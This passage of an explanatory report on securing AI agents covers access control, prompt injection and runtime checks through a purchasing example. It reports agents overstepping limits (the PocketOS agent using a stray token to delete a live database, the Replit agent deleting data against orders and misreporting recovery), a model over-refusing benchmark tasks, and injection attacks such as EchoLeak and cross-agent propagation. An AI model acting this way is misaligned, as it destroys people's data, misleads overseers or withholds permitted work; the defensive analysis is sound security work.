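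Delegation also requires a person to delegate access. Suppliers' emails can arrive when no buyer is logged in, so the purchase-order agent may need to obtain access on its own behalf. Its token then identifies no person, and the company has to record elsewhere who is responsible for the agent. Bradshaw recommends a named sponsor. Chains of agents are even harder to manage. If the purchase-order agent asks a second agent to compare prices, a token can list every party in the chain, but according to Darinor, nobody enforces such chains yet.

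### What the standards bodies have settled

Most of the technology for managing agents' identities and permissions is older than AI agents, and NIST wants companies to use it. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed building example systems from commercial products and existing standards. The project would cover agents inside a company but not agents from untrusted outsiders. NIST also asked the public, among other things, how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable.

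The NCCoE's project on agent identity received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Since then, NIST (2026) has finalised general guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse, and in October *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles for agents in particular. The project's main product will be a practice guide with a worked example. In November the project was still collecting comments, according to its web page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE).

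A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and is continuing it under the name AIMS. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a proposal from an engineer at Anthropic, applies the draft to platforms that run many agents for one customer. Each agent gets an identifier that the platform never gives to another agent, which would prevent the shared-account problem on those platforms. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, another standards body, recommended delegation instead of impersonation. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) is a guide to the many competing proposals, two of which have independently taken the name AAuth.

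A company can therefore already give its agent a separate identity and short-lived tokens, but the standards do not yet cover how to turn a task into permissions. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to translate the agent's "mission", usually a sentence or two in ordinary language, into specific access requests, but their draft does not cover that step. Someone at the valve company still has to work out which permissions the agent needs to "keep the factory supplied".

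### Limiting what an agent can reach

Companies limit agents in several ways, and each limit also rules out some useful work. The examples in this table are for the purchase-order agent:

| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves open | Useful work it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least privilege: read suppliers and open orders, create orders | Changing bank details, deleting records | A bad order within its rights | Correcting a supplier's outdated address |
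| Read-only access | Placing or changing any order | Leaking prices; a bad draft that a buyer copies | Ordering before noon when no buyer is free |
| Separate test and live systems | Errors in testing that reach real suppliers | Errors in live use; live credentials left in the test system | Testing with current orders and prices |
| Sandbox | Reaching files, programs and networks outside it | Damage to anything connected to it | Tasks that need an unconnected system |
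| Wrapper interface with a few simple functions | Every operation without a function | Misuse of those functions; other routes to the same system | Unusual orders, such as split deliveries |

A wrapper could offer the agent a single function for orders, with fields for the supplier, part, quantity and price. Ordinary code behind the function holds the credential, rejects any price above the factory's limit and calls the ordering system. This works as long as the agent can't reach the ordering system any other way. An agent that can also run commands on the same computer may find another credential and call the ordering system directly.

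Sandboxes have a similar weakness because they don't protect the systems they are connected to. Railway's *Changelog #0308* (2026) introduced isolated virtual computers that coding agents can work in and that customers can destroy after each task. Customers can also connect them to the private network of their existing services and databases. Developers have good reasons to do so, such as when an agent needs a database to fix a program that uses one.

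Isolation matters particularly for agents that run on an employee's own computer, because they usually run under the employee's local account and can read the same files, including any that contain keys. NIST suggests putting such agents in a tightly controlled container.

Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful in combination. Booth and colleagues ask whether a user who may see certain pieces of information may also see the answer an agent assembles from them. An agent that combines delivery dates, stock levels and open orders could reveal the factory's production plan to someone who may see each of these but not the plan. None of the limits in the table reliably stops this, because every individual request is permitted.

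### Why permissions keep growing

People notice a missing permission within the hour because it stops a run, but an excessive one causes no trouble until there is an accident or an attack. Suppose an agent handles the 100 emails that reach the purchasing mailbox each day, and tight permissions block two of them. A buyer has to step in both times, and the IT team can end the complaints in minutes by giving the agent a broader role. That role may also let the agent change bank details, but this could do no harm for years, so nobody has an equally regular reason to narrow the role again.

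Excessive access is a bigger problem with agents than with ordinary software, because nobody can list an agent's operations in advance and its owners discover many of its needs only when something fails. Early projects are also under pressure to show results, and NIST observes that a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get one working. Set-up screens can also encourage excessive access if the broadest permission is the easiest to choose.

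People asked to approve each new permission start to click "allow" without reading once they have seen many requests. An alternative is just-in-time access, which grants an additional right for one task and then withdraws it. NIST notes that this is still far from universal. A company could also remove permissions that the agent has not used, but this may remove one that the agent needs only at the end of the year.

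### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, just over 30 hours after the deletion.

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a version of the service for testing. It came across a credential that did not match and chose to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, which hosted PocketOS. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which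 programs give Railway commands. The API deleted the volume, which held the live database, without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.

The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars whose bookings no longer existed. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. But Crane wrote that his customers were already working again, with large gaps in their data.

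In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that the company later recovered the whole database. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The deletion had also made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that every token had full rights and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab lists tokens for an account, a workspace or a single project and environment, as well as OAuth access with specific permissions for outside apps. He concedes that the set-up screen did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave the token more access than it needed. Both may be partly right, because the ordinary tokens on Abdelwahab's list differ in where they apply, and he mentions none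 that covers only domain changes. If Crane's domains belonged to the live service, a project token for that environment would probably still have allowed the agent to delete the volume.

Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which advertises guardrails that can stop commands from altering or destroying live systems. He adds that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in another of its restrictions. Neither account includes an explanation from Cursor of why nothing stopped the request.

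When Crane asked the agent about the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed this would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what produced the action, though headlines called this one a confession. The agent's explanation does fit the facts Crane reports, including that the agent had instructions against destructive commands.

Almost every link in this chain had a control that could have interrupted it:

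| Link in the chain | Control | Situation in April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent chooses deletion as a repair | Instruction to ask before destructive actions | Present, but it did not work |
| It finds a token in an unrelated file | Sandbox with only the task's files | The agent could read the file |
| The token still works | Short expiry time | The token was long-lived |
| A token for domains can delete volumes | Rights limited by operation | Apparently unavailable for ordinary tokens |
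| A task in staging reaches live data | Token or network access limited to staging | Narrower tokens existed; PocketOS used an account-wide one |
| The API deletes at once | Delay, or confirmation by a person | The dashboard had a 48-hour delay; the API had none |
| The backups disappear too | Copy elsewhere under a separate login | Railway's offsite copies survived; PocketOS's newest copy was three months old |

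Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API and also delays the deletion of backups. This is probably the most dependable of these controls for mistakes that someone notices within two days, because nobody has to predict what an agent will do. A confirmation step is weaker unless it goes to a person by a separate route, since an agent that can request a deletion can usually confirm it too.

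By Crane's account, nobody decided to give the agent access to live systems. The agent could use the permissions he had given it plus those of every credential it could find, so a review of only the permissions granted to it would have missed the token. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* nevertheless says that PocketOS allowed the agent production-level access, and Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* blames the deletion partly on a decision to give an agent access to live systems.

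### Whether ordinary access-control failures explain such cases

Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that such deletions are "tool failures" and not really agent failures. NIST's specialists take a related view, noting that broad access, shared credentials and permanent keys have troubled companies for decades. Abdelwahab points out that Railway's API treated the agent's request exactly as it would have treated an automated script's. Madden writes for a company that makes database tools, and Railway had a reputation to protect, but the argument should still be tested on its merits.

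Changing one part of the PocketOS case at a time tests this argument. The database would have survived if the agent's token had only worked for domains, or if the agent had run in a sandbox without the token. Both are ordinary controls, so the argument holds for prevention. Under the same controls as in the actual case, a conventional script would have stopped with an error when the credential did not match, because nobody would have programmed it to search other files for a token and delete a volume. A human engineer could have done what the agent did, but would have had more opportunity to notice that the token was for something else.

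The deletion required both excessive access and an agent that looked for a way around an obstacle. Until then, the token had been on disk without causing a disaster. Although NIST's post emphasises old problems, it also warns that agents may try several routes to a goal and use forgotten credentials to gain more rights, even when their own authorisation is strictly limited. Companies that have had poorly managed permissions for years therefore cannot assume that the same permissions are equally safe with an agent.

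The Replit case of July 2025 fits this explanation. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out the coding agent on Replit, a platform for building and hosting applications. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Unlike the PocketOS agent, it needed no stray token, because the platform gave it direct access to the live database and the ban on changes was only an instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced automatic separation of development and live databases, a long-established precaution in software.

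Such precautions help less when an agent needs risky permissions for its normal work. The purchase-order agent must be able to create orders, so no permission setting can stop it from ordering 300 valves that the factory does not need. Catching that requires examining the order itself.

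## Defending agents against instructions hidden in what they read

The purchase-order agent reads whatever arrives in the purchasing mailbox, and anyone who knows the address can write to it. Suppose a supplier's quotation contains an instruction for any software processing the email to reply with the prices other suppliers have offered. The instruction is in white type on a white background, so a buyer would never notice it, but the model receives it with the rest of the text and may treat it as part of its task.

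This is prompt injection, in which an agent mistakenly treats text in the material it reads as instructions. Security researchers call it indirect when the text comes from outside material such as an email, and direct when the user types it. The attacker needs no password, because even an agent with narrow credentials can read the prices and send email.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

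Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and programmers largely fixed the problem by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no separate input for data, so everything in the single input that the harness sends can affect its reply. The harness can mark where the email begins and ends, and developers can train the model to give the marked text less authority. This training usually works, but it doesn't enforce the separation, so the model sometimes still follows instructions in the email.

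Ordinary emails also contain requests that a purchasing agent should follow, such as a supplier asking the company to put a reference number on its order. The agent therefore can't ignore every instruction in an email and has to judge which ones the sender is entitled to give. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user had named no action and left the agent to do whatever the material called for. "Deal with the suppliers' emails" is a riskier instruction than "create an order for each quotation that matches an open request".

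### When an injection becomes dangerous

An injection can do little harm through an agent that only summarises public web pages for its user. An agent can leak secrets when it reads text from outsiders, has access to private data and can send data out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. The purchase-order agent meets all three conditions, since it reads suppliers' emails, can access the factory's price ceiling and can write replies.

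Confidential data may leave an organisation by a route that is hard to spot. In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. An attacker only had to send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email together with internal documents and follow the instructions. They told it to put confidential text into the web address of an image, which the employee's browser then requested without a click. The email also got past Microsoft's filter for detecting injections. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and repaired it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It reported no sign that anyone had used the flaw against a customer. The repair closed this route, but a model that reads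 outsiders' emails alongside internal files remains exposed to the same kind of attack.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranked the hijacking of an agent's goals first in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* of December 2025. Misuse of tools came second, and abuse of identities and privileges third.

Two months earlier, Meta had proposed the *Agents Rule of Two*. Under this rule, an agent may have at most two of the following properties unless a person supervises it or another reliable check is in place: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with outsiders.

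Each way of following this rule has a drawback for the valve company. It could accept quotations only from known suppliers through a form with fixed fields, but then it would miss offers from new ones. It could keep the price ceiling and competitors' offers from the agent, but the agent couldn't compare prices without them. Or it could have the agent draft orders and replies for a buyer to send, which would take up the buyer's time. The rule also doesn't guarantee safety, because an agent with no access to secrets can still order 4,000 valves instead of 400.

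### Training and filtering

Developers train models on examples of injected instructions so that the models learn to ignore them. A company can also add a filter that removes or flags suspicious text before the model reads it, or have the harness repeat the real task after content such as an email. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, and recent models are much harder to fool than older ones.

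In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to hijack 13 models with hidden instructions. They succeeded in 8,648 of them, about 3%. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% that depended more on the model's family and training method than on its general ability. The participants could see the whole conversation, unlike a supplier emailing a mailbox that an agent reads.

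Anthropic published newer results in July 2026, from a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The figures below appear in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026):

| Model | Attacker succeeds on one attempt | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

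If every attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance, 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time. The lower figure of 20% suggests that the model resists some attacks almost every time and is much weaker against others. An attacker who finds an attack that works can reuse it.

An attack's chance of success depends on the setting as well as the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted attacks in the chat well but was easier to attack through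 tools and outside content. The valve company can therefore infer little about the risk from its mailbox from a low attack success rate in chat or coding.

Ma and colleagues found that filters can stop every fixed attack in a benchmark but let many through once attackers adapt to them. A separate model can instead check the agent's proposed actions, which adds some delay. The checking model in *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduced the average attack success rate by 77.3% and the share of completed tasks by only 2.8 percentage points, though roughly a quarter of the previously successful attacks still got through.

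Many of these studies use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and a fixed set of attacks. It no longer distinguishes well between the strongest models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapted it for groups of agents and tested models without added defences. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5.

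A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent is doing less. Fable 5 refused 52 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks even when they contained no attack, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded, but the model often put off financial actions when the request left out details. AgentDojo is still useful for measuring how much ordinary work a defence prevents.

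### Planning before reading: CaMeL

Some designs assume that an injection will eventually fool a model, and limit what it can cause. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, fixes the agent's plan before any model reads untrusted text. It develops an earlier idea of Willison's, in which one model has the tools and another reads the untrusted material. For the purchase-order agent it would work like this:

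1. A planning model receives the company's instructions and descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that reads the email, extracts the part, quantity and price, looks up the supplier, fetches the factory's open orders, and creates a purchase order if everything matches.
2. Ordinary code runs this program and stores the email in a variable. The planning model never receives its contents.
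3. To extract the price, the code passes the email to a second model, which has no tools and can only return the requested values.
4. The code keeps track of where each value came from, including values calculated from others.
5. Before each tool call, the code checks the company's policy on these origins. For example, the policy may allow a quantity from a supplier's email but not a change of bank details.

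The hidden paragraph may still fool the second model, but that model cannot send anything, and the program has no step that emails competitors' prices. An attacker can still make the second model return wrong values, such as the wrong quantity. The email can also determine which of the program's existing branches runs. Comparing the quantity with the factory's open order would catch some of these errors.

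Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models. On the adapted version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. They had switched off the policies in step 5, so this improvement came from separating the plan from the data.

On a second benchmark, with 112 tasks in managing industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the agent could not add a step after seeing a result. If the supplier is missing from the records, an ordinary agent can decide to ask a buyer, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already contains that step. Some programs also continued with the wrong data, for example when a tool could not find the requested machine or dates and returned something close instead.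 In purchasing, this could mean ordering a similar valve of the wrong diameter.

CaMeL is also slow, at least with older models. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that, on AgentDojo under attack, the average task with Gemini 2.5 Flash took 11 seconds without a defence and 165 seconds with CaMeL, while input rose from about 12,000 tokens to 127,000. With Llama 3.3 70B, the time rose from 14 to 105 seconds. The models also produced far more output (Gemini's output was 28 times as long in tokens), which probably explains much of the delay. If the 28-second valve order slowed down by the same factors, it would take between three and seven minutes, which is fast enough for most emails but far too slow for a telephone call.

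Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, suggest storing plans known to be safe and reusing them for recurring requests. This would suit a mailbox where most quotations need the same steps, and someone could review the plan once. They also warn about upkeep. CaMeL needs a policy for each tool, and a large company may have hundreds of tools, so inconsistent or duplicated policies could build up unnoticed.

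### How an injection crosses between agents

A company might try to follow Meta's rule by dividing the work between two agents. One reads suppliers' emails and writes a summary, and the other reads the summary and places orders. If the summary repeats an instruction hidden in an email, the second agent may follow it because it treats the first agent's output as trusted.

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a planted instruction can pass from one agent to another and be carried out even when every agent uses CaMeL. In their example, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information on job applicants, then asked a third agent to send a summary to an employee. An instruction planted in the database was passed on with the summary. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request and based its plan on it, so it also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.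 Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their benchmark worked this way.

Their remedy gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The code blocks anything that came from a tool from entering the instruction channel, and data keeps its record of origin when it passes to the next agent. With this change, no attack in the benchmark succeeded. The task completion rate on the equipment benchmark fell another 3.2 points on average, and less than one point for the two strongest models. The code can still miss some indirect influences, for example when an untrusted value determines whether a later assignment happens at all.

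### Labelling data: FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a design from Microsoft. Its model still chooses one step at a time, but the harness tracks what has influenced each choice:

1. The harness labels each piece of data by trust and by who may read it. The company's instructions are trusted, a supplier's email is untrusted, and only the purchasing staff may read the factory's €12 ceiling.
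2. When a tool returns untrusted data, the harness stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it.
3. If the agent needs a fact from the email, an isolated second model extracts it, and the result keeps the untrusted label. The harness can restrict the answer to yes or no, which leaves almost no room for an injected instruction.
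4. If the main model reads the email itself, the harness treats everything the model requests afterwards as untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with the company's rules. One rule allows actions with consequences only if no untrusted text has influenced them. Another allows data to go only to people who may read it.

The company can set looser rules for particular details. It might let the quantity and price come from the email, as long as no untrusted text has influenced the decision to order or the choice of supplier.

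The rule on readers also prevents accidental leaks, such as an agent pasting the €12 ceiling into a reply to the supplier. But it can block harmless replies too, because the harness cannot trace which parts of the input influenced the output. Once the model has read the ceiling, everything it writes carries the same restriction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model. The attack figures leave out cases that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successes. The other columns give the share of tasks completed without an attack:

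| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The checks stopped the attacks in both designs. Hiding untrusted data in variables let the agent complete more tasks under those checks, except for the travel tasks, where the rules already allowed most actions and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a model that reasons before it answers, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

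Many of the failures were deliberate. Several banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid. The purchase-order agent has a similar difficulty because its job is to act on suppliers' emails. It would depend heavily on the yes-or-no answers in step 3, which Costa and colleagues did not test because most of the benchmark's tasks did not need them. They note that the calls to the second model add time and tokens, but give no figures.

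Labels also have to survive long runs, in which the harness summarises older parts of the conversation to save space. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe two ways this can go wrong. If a summary loses its labels, a supplier's claim about new bank details can later look like an established fact. They cite tests of 49 combinations of models and memory systems, 48 of which kept claims but dropped the limits on their use. Labelling each stored memory with its source's level of authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. If a summary instead takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, one email makes the whole history untrusted and blocks later orders. Summarising trusted and untrusted material separately is one way to avoid this. The same labels can also serve as fields in an audit trail.

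### Whether better models will solve the problem

Costa and colleagues argue that training and filters cannot give the strong assurance that critical uses require, because they only make a successful attack less likely. The security specialist Bruce Schneier holds that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, though he wrote on his blog, Schneier on Security, that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

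Others are more hopeful. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as nearly immune to hidden instructions in Anthropic's own software, and no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios for browser agents. The Decoder suggested in its headline that the model may have solved the problem for browsers. A reader of Schneier's post disputed the claim that a solution is impossible, arguing that the evidence concerned a different kind of attack and that future models need not process trusted and untrusted text in a single stream. The 2026 results don't rule out such models, but they come from models that still combine the two.

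The browser result is impressive, but zero successes in 129 scenarios would still be compatible with a true rate of about 2%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks. A failure rate of 0.2% would be excellent if the failures were accidents spread evenly over all emails, but it is less reassuring against an attacker who chooses the text and can send another email for free if the first one fails.

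Containment also interferes less with the work of better models. With CaMeL, the strongest models lost fewer completed tasks than the weaker ones did, and FIDES worked better with a model that could reason. The purchase-order agent repeats a few predictable steps, so a fixed plan would probably hinder it less than it hindered the agents in these benchmarks. Even with a perfect model, the plan would be useful because it would also stop the agent from improvising when a supplier is missing from the records.

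## Automatic checks before an action, and what they cost

Neither permissions nor defences against injection guarantee that the purchase-order agent orders the right number of valves, so the company also has to examine the order. A runtime check is an automatic test of an agent's action while the agent is working. It can allow the action, block it or escalate it to a person for a decision.

### One order through a check

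For the valve order, a check could work like this:

1. The model requests a purchase order for 400 valves at €11.80 each. Code around the ordering tool intercepts the request before it reaches the ordering system.
2. The code extracts the details that the rules need. These include the agent's identity and role, the tool, the supplier, the quantity and price, the system that will receive the request, and the number of orders the agent has placed recently.
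3. Ordinary code tests these details against the company's rules. The supplier is approved, the price is below €12 and the quantity matches the factory's request, but the total of €4,720 is above €4,000.
4. The check returns a decision. A price above €12 would have blocked the order. A total above €4,000 escalates it, so the harness holds the order until a buyer decides.

*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a system with the same three outcomes. A separate service makes the decision, and the code around the tool enforces it. The service in *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) can also correct a request, for example by removing an access key before the call goes out.

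Extracting the details of a request takes some care, because dangerous text can be in an unexpected place, such as an order's delivery notes. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes Aegis, a checking tool that collects the text from every level of a request and scans it for signs of risk before applying the company's rules.

The rule on approval is a short condition:

escalate if tool = "create order" and quantity × price > €4,000

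This rule gives the same answer for the same order every time and needs no language model, but it covers only what it states. If the agent places two separate orders of 200 valves, each costs €2,360 and neither needs approval. A second rule on the total ordered from one supplier in a day would catch this, which is one reason to give the check a record of recent orders.

When a check blocks a request, the harness has to return a response to the model. In *ElephantBroker* (2026), the agent receives an error message with the reason. If the reason is that the price is too high, the agent can request a better offer from the supplier instead of repeating the blocked request. The same message may also lead it to try to get around the rule, for example by splitting the order.

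### Before, during and after the action

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) sets out a framework for turning laws, contracts and company policies into checks on an agent's actions. A hard rule blocks the action. A soft rule allows it but imposes a penalty, such as slowing the agent down afterwards, and an escalation rule sends it to a person.

Hard rules, such as the price limit and the list of approved suppliers, should be checked before the action whenever the request and the company's records contain enough information to apply them. If a buyer changes an escalated order from 400 valves to 500, SARC runs these checks again on the changed order.

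A check during the action can use information that wasn't available at the start. If the agent uploads 50 orders in one file, a check that keeps a running total can stop the upload when the total reaches the day's budget, though the orders already accepted remain. A check after the action can compare the result with the request, and might find that the ordering system recorded 4,000 valves instead of the number requested. The check is too late to prevent that order, but it can stop the agent from taking another step.

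Besanson tested the framework in a simulation of 1,000 purchase orders, repeated 50 times. The simulated agent tried to spend as much as possible, and orders above €50,000 needed approval. When checks ran only afterwards, an average of 26.8 of these orders per run went out without approval. Rules in the harness, a separate policy engine and SARC each stopped all unapproved orders above the limit.

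In the simulation, the agent breached a soft limit on daily spending about 99 times under SARC, compared with 937 times under the policy engine. SARC was the only design that slowed the agent down after a breach, and Besanson expects a policy engine with the same response to do about as well. The results therefore support choosing the right response for each rule, but not preferring SARC to another system that does so. The simulation included no attacks, and its delays of up to 21 milliseconds per step were assumed.

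Besanson also simulated imperfect checks. When the rules missed 10% of violations and enforcement failed 5% of the time, 3.66 large orders per 1,000 went out without approval. Multiplying the rates gives nearly the same result: 26.8 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 3.9. This suggests that the remaining violations depend on both the errors in the checks and how often the agent attempts a violation, although Besanson concludes that they depend on the errors rather than on how often the agent could commit one. If an agent attempts twice as many forbidden orders, twice as many get past the same check.

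### Where to keep the rule

A company can keep the same rule in any of four places, which Besanson ranks from weakest to strongest. For the €12 limit, they compare as follows:

| Place | How it works | How a dearer order could still go out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | The model's instructions include the limit | The model ignores or misreads it |
| Orchestration code | The harness compares the price before it calls the ordering tool | The agent reaches the ordering system another way, such as a command line |
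| Tool | The ordering tool refuses higher prices | Another tool can also create orders |
| Outside policy layer | A gateway in front of the ordering system refuses, whichever program sends the order | Someone sets the rule wrongly, or a route bypasses the gateway |

SARC never allows a hard rule to exist only in the prompt. Besanson still recommends telling the model about the rules, because this leads to fewer blocked requests and fewer cases sent to people. At the valve company, instructions in the prompt could save time while the gateway enforces the limit.

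The outside layer may not have the information it needs. A gateway can read the price in an order, but the €12 ceiling is in the factory's request, so the gateway has to look it up. A fixed limit such as "no order above €50,000" is much easier to enforce at the gateway.

The company also has to decide what the harness should do with orders when the checking service does not respond. If it blocks them all, purchasing stops until the service recovers. If it lets them through, they go unchecked, possibly without anyone noticing. Blocking is usually safer for orders that the company cannot easily cancel.

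### Checks that run alongside the agent

An action normally waits for its check to finish, so the check adds to the run's latency. The harness can instead start the check and the tool call together, so that the step takes only as long as the longer of the two, rather than their sum. For example, a 0.6-second check adds no delay to a one-second tool call.

The disadvantage is that the action may have taken effect before the check finishes. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) give an example from tests of coding agents, in which an attacker supplied a tool called validate_patch that worked as described but also deleted a system file containing password data. An existing defence, AgentSentinel, watched events as they happened, recognised the deletion and stopped the program, but only after the file was gone. Joos and Pradel point out that an attacker could split a larger attack into small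 steps, each of which finishes before the defence reacts.

A parallel check can still be enough if it finishes within the reversibility window, the period before the cost of undoing an action starts to rise. If the ordering system holds new orders for five minutes before sending them to suppliers, a one-second check leaves ample time to cancel an order. A parallel check is not enough for an email that contains a confidential price, because the company cannot recall the email once it is sent. Like speculative execution, parallel checks also suit actions that only read data within the company.

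### How long checks take

Testing a rule takes very little time. In *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), fixed checks such as a search for personal data took 30 to 400 microseconds, while checks by a language model took 150 to 500 milliseconds. In *Governed MCP* (2026), which reports both kinds within one system, the model took 358 milliseconds, roughly 30,000 times as long as everything else combined (11.3 microseconds).

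Verifying identities and signatures is also fast. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), all the checks for a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds on a laptop, though the test did not cover heavy loads. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) measured a median of 97 microseconds with every protection switched on, most of it spent signing and verifying a record of each decision.

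Aegis took much longer, with a median of 8.3 milliseconds, although it does not call a large model either. Its figure covers the request to a separate service, the check and the reply, so it is probably closer to what a company would experience. For the three tool calls in the valve order, that comes to about 25 milliseconds in a run of 28 seconds.

Checks that use a model take longer, and the added time depends mainly on how often they use it. StepGuard, the small checking model that Zheng and colleagues trained, examines every call. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) uses faster tests first and sends only the unclear cases to a model. AgentBouncer also begins with fixed rules and earlier decisions, but it examines system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file or contacts another computer.

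| System | Test | Added time | False alarms | Attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aegis | 1,000 calls timed; 500 harmless calls and 48 attacks judged | 8.3 ms per call (median); 23.1 ms at the 99th percentile | 1.2% of harmless calls | All 48 blocked |
| Agent-Sentry | Recorded runs of seven agents, including banking, travel and shopping | 0.073 s per run | 3.6% of harmless runs | 96.8% blocked |
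| StepGuard | AgentDojo tasks | 600 ms per call; 2.5 s per task, or 7.24% of task time | 24% of 50 safe runs in a separate, harder test | Success rate cut from 25.1% to 1.2% |
| AgentBouncer | Software repair tasks; 340 attacks | 47 s per task, from about 60 s to about 108 s | 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed | Success rate cut from 99.4% to 10.6% |

These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the systems, because the delays apply to different units of work. A coding agent's single command can trigger a great many system calls, so AgentBouncer has far more to examine than a system that checks only the command. The baseline success rates also differ, since the 340 attacks succeeded almost every time against an unprotected agent, but only a quarter of those in StepGuard's test did.

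The false alarm rates are even harder to compare. Aegis's harmless calls were routine database queries, file reads, web requests and text processing. Half of the 50 safe runs in StepGuard's separate test contained an attack that the agent had not carried out, so the model had to distinguish failed attacks from successful ones. Aegis might also raise many false alarms on failed attacks, and StepGuard might raise few on routine calls.

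In each case the developers tested their own system, which Nian and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Aegis's perfect score on 48 attacks is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The browser test, which had no successful attack in 129 scenarios, is also compatible with a small failure rate.

### Saving time with earlier decisions

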